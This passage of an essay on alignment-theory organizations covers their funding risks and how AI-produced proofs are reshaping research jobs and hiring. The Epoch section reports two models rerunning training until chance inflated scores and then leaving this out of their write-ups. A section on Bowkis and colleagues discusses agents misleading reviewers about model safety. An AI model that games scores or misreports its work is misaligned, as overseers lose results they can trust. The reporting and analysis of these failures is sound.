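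### Depending on a host or on a grant

A grant usually has an end date, but until then the recipient can hire whom it likes and change direction within the grant's terms. A host institution can fund a team indefinitely, but it can also close the team at any time, subject to employment law and any agreement with the team. Because the researchers are the host's employees, they need new funding, a new employer and possibly permission to take their software if they want to leave together.

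MIRI closed its agent foundations team although it could have afforded to keep it, which is the clearest warning for Simplex. A large endowment protects a team from running out of money, but its host can still close it after losing faith in the research. A host can also part with a team on generous terms, as ARC did when it transferred $4.55 million to METR.

Researchers at Resolution depend on both their funder and their leaders. Coefficient Giving could decline to renew the grant, and Resolution's leaders could move money from one area to another. 80,000 Hours asked Irving whether he might put everything into a single approach if superintelligence seemed very close. He gave three reasons not to. Extra spending on one area has diminishing returns, so the others would still deserve some money. People will probably disagree until the last moment about how close superintelligence is. And researchers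 who fear sudden dismissal can't work well, so he wants them to know that Resolution won't suddenly cut off their area's resources. This is a reassuring statement of intent, but a new director or a smaller second grant could change it.

| | ARC | Simplex | A research area at Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | ARC | Astera | Resolution |
| Main source of money | Grants and donations | Astera's endowment | One grant from Coefficient Giving |
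| Who could end the work | ARC's board, or its funders | Astera | Resolution's leaders, or Coefficient Giving |
| Highest salary advertised | $400,000 | $400,000 | $930,000 |

ARC has remained independent, though it still has only five full-time researchers and has to raise its own money. Resolution's founders describe ARC as an excellent institution that is also growing. At Resolution's launch, they listed ARC's specialty, estimating the probability of rare events, among the subjects that interested them, but three weeks later Irving didn't name it among Resolution's initial areas. The two organizations could therefore collaborate. Resolution could also build its own team in the subject and offer ARC's researchers a large raise to join.

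ARC's independence will matter most if its main plan fails. Christiano and the other two board members could then close ARC or choose a new question without a host's approval. To do the same, Simplex's founders would have to persuade Astera, and a research director at Resolution would have to persuade Irving.

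## How AI that does mathematics changes the jobs

Until the second half of 2026, a theory group that needed a hard proof had to hire someone who could find one. On September 8 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, after working on it with the company's model Claude. In early December OpenAI announced a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that people have solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September.

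### What is left for a theorist

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Within a day, Lean's users had confirmed that the proof was correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which lists four checks: that the code compiled, that the proof was valid, that the Riemann hypothesis was stated correctly, and that the code proved that exact statement. The last two were manageable because experts had already written and vetted a formal version of the hypothesis.

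Alignment theorists rarely have a statement precise enough to formalize. ARC has no formal definition of a mechanistic estimate, so someone would have to choose one before putting ARC's matching sampling principle into Lean. If the definition is careless, an AI system might prove the principle overnight for a trivial reason. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Forethought, expects conceptual alignment research to be harder to automate than experiments because it has no verifiable signal of progress. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) counts benchmark design as conceptual work too.

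Even in ordinary mathematics, a valid proof may not prove what readers think it does. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the paper released with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but in a different way. The Lean proof for the Poincaré result also takes a different route from the papers and covers only their central claim, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*. Anyone who wanted to use the papers' other results would have to check them separately.

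AI may supply some of the ideas in a proof as well as the tedious steps. In the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing which two ideas to combine and finding the right setting for them. After that, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge and came up with dozens of surprising steps. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the collaboration produced over 250,000 pages, which would take about 20 working years to read at 50 pages a day. A theorist who works this way may spend much more time finding out what a proof depends on than writing one.

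AI can also disprove assumptions that theorists' results depend on. In October OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Many computer scientists had assumed it was true, and anyone whose theorem depended on it now needs another argument. Groups such as RESI that hope to prove safety under stated mathematical assumptions face the same risk, though it's better to learn that an assumption is false before AI developers rely on it.

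### Resolution's division of labor

Resolution's founders published their plan in June, before any of these results. Their most dramatic example of AI mathematics at the time was the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. They proposed to divide the work roughly as follows:

1. Experienced researchers choose the problems and definitions, which the founders suspect is the hardest part of mathematics.
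2. AI models look for informal proofs and run experiments.
3. Researchers use the theory to predict what further experiments will show, and the models run those experiments.
4. The researchers drop or revise whatever fails, and the cycle starts again.

Much of this is ordinary engineering, such as writing instructions for coding agents, building tests, and giving each model a way to check its work against a model from another family. The founders expected to start with people and models building a large body of work together, as programmers already do with coding agents, rather than with models working alone through a list of problems.

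The third step matters because theory and experiment can catch different mistakes. Suppose models produce 100 results, of which 20 are right, and a check passes 90% of the right results and 20% of the wrong ones. After one check, 18 right and 16 wrong results remain, so barely half are right. A second, independent check leaves about 16 right and 3 wrong, or 84% right. But if the second check passes the same wrong results as the first, it removes none of them, leaving about 16 right and 16 wrong.

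The founders also want to record how good researchers choose problems, so that models can learn to do it. If that works, Resolution will eventually need fewer of the senior people it is now recruiting.

### ARC's automation lead

When Christiano returned to ARC, he said it was hiring an automation lead. An August listing on Effective Altruism's job board is very probably for this post, although its text doesn't name the employer and an AI system wrote the description. The job is in Berkeley and pays $200,000 to $600,000 a year. The automation lead would build software that lets AI systems do difficult mathematical research, test new models as they come out, and help researchers decide which parts of their work to automate first.

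If the listing is ARC's, its top salary is 50% higher than the highest salary ARC advertises for a researcher. ARC would then be willing to pay more for someone who can get AI systems to do mathematics than for a mathematician.

Some of ARC's problems suit this approach very well. For example, the automation lead could have a hundred agents each try to improve the cumulant method for deeper networks, score every attempt against a long sampling run, and show the researchers only the best three. However, ARC has no comparable way to score the advice its estimator would need about a trained network.

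### Mistakes that reviewers don't catch

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Pfau, co-wrote this warning about plans like their own a month before Resolution launched.

Some researchers call a task crisp if it has a clear test of success, as a mathematical proof does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Others are dangerous because people systematically misjudge them. Alignment research has many of these dangerous tasks, because nobody can safely release a powerful model to see whether it does harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about the model's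 behavior in the world.

People make mistakes in such judgments too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because training rewards agents for work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and training removes 90% of the obvious ones but none of the subtle ones. The work looks much better because only 28 mistakes remain, but 71% of those are subtle. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, and so reveal to the model being tested that it's a test.

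Another reason is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model has no hidden goals, and each had a 50% chance of missing such goals if they existed. If the papers' errors are independent, all ten would miss them about once in a thousand cases. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all miss the goals when it is false, the chance is about 5%, or fifty times higher. Scientists usually discover errors like this when later work contradicts them, but in alignment the later evidence could be a catastrophe.

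#### An example from debate

The history of AI debate suggests that this warning applies to theorists too, even though proofs are precise. In 2018 Irving and two colleagues used complexity theory to show that a judge with limited time could settle extremely hard questions by watching two debaters, provided that both play perfectly. That result is correct, and a proof of it written in Lean would pass every check.

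But the theorem doesn't apply to the physics debates that people won with long, flawed arguments, because it assumes perfect players, who would have found the mistakes. The error was to assume that real debaters play close enough to perfectly, which no proof checker can test. Complexity theorists routinely make such assumptions, so a reviewer could easily accept this one. An AI agent rewarded for theorems its reviewers like could learn to rely on assumptions like this.

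The example also supports Resolution's plan, since an experiment exposed what the proof left out. The experimenters could tell that the wrong side had won because physics problems have known answers. This check would be much weaker for questions that no person can answer, which are the ones people most need debate for.

So for theorists, the warning applies mainly to choosing assumptions and interpreting results, which are still a large part of the job, and much less to the proofs.

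#### Where AI researchers did better than people

Some evidence, however, suggests that AI may not always need human taste. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

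All these problems came with public benchmarks, though, and eight hours is a short time to develop a training method. Chen and colleagues distinguish their task from those that worry Bowkis and colleagues, in which a fallible person has to decide whether a solution works.

### Epoch's test of AI researchers

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested agents that also had to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared their results with those of a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, at a cost of thousands of dollars.

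OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% ignoring how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, though their notes indicated that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly, and Sol's omitted them. Newer models that already had knowledge of the human method still didn't fully match it, so implementing the idea was difficult, as was thinking of it.

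This is only weak evidence about theory. Epoch tested two models on one problem, and stronger models have come out since. The task was experimental, and its scores were noisy enough that an agent could inflate them by trying again, but repeating an invalid proof doesn't make it valid. The comparison was also demanding, because the human method was a published success. Many human researchers with the same budget would presumably have failed too.

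The misleading write-ups are more relevant to theorists. Lean can stop an agent from passing off a false proof, but the agent can still exaggerate what a theorem means for real AI systems.

Agents can also be very useful to researchers long before they can replace them. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes the estimate. An employer who believes both findings should want people who are good at directing AI agents and skeptical of what the agents report.

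### What this does to hiring

The organizations have announced only some of the changes one would expect:

| | Announced | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judgment | Resolution wants experienced researchers to direct its AI systems | Other theory groups will compete harder for the same people |
| Engineering | ARC is looking for an automation lead | The job paying up to $600,000 is ARC's |
| Computing | Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI models | Computing could cost small groups as much as salaries |
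| Training | Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring | AI will reduce the number of junior posts elsewhere |

AI developers also compete for senior people. Anthropic (2026) has opened a residency for professors, company founders and senior engineers from other fields, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic says that AI research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing. The residency requires no background in machine learning, so Anthropic is looking for many of the same mathematicians and physicists as ARC and Resolution.

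Computing could change small groups' budgets even more than salaries do. In 2024 Timaeus asked for $55,000 for eight months of computing, or about $13,000 a year for each member of its team. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, 3,000 hours on one of the chips Epoch used would cost $7,500. A researcher who ran one project of that size every week would spend $390,000 a year, more than the roughly $220,000 that ARC's researchers earned on average in 2024. If all five researchers at ARC had done this in 2024, its costs that year would have been about $2 million higher, and its runway at the end of the year would have been nine months instead of sixteen. Proof attempts may need much less computing than training experiments, so these figures are closer to an upper limit for a group that mainly does mathematics.

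The effect on newcomers is the least certain. A mentor could once give a junior researcher a small, well-defined problem that produced a useful result and taught the newcomer something. AI systems are now best at such problems. A mentor in a hurry will be tempted to give the problem to a model instead, and the newcomer then loses practice that might have improved their judgment. But Resolution's founders don't give AI as their reason for avoiding people who need mentoring, and ARC was still recruiting visitors and MATS scholars in the autumn of 2026. AI could also help newcomers learn the background faster, which would matter a lot in agent foundations, where learning it takes up about half of a short fellowship.

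Employers will probably have to change how they choose people, too. A model can now solve the mathematics and computer science puzzles in ARC's take-home test for the applicant. Dovetail and Arcadia paid candidates to write research proposals, which are closer to what a theorist will still have to do, although a model can help with those as well. A ten-week visit is expensive, but it lets an employer watch someone choose a problem, notice that the definition is wrong and start again.
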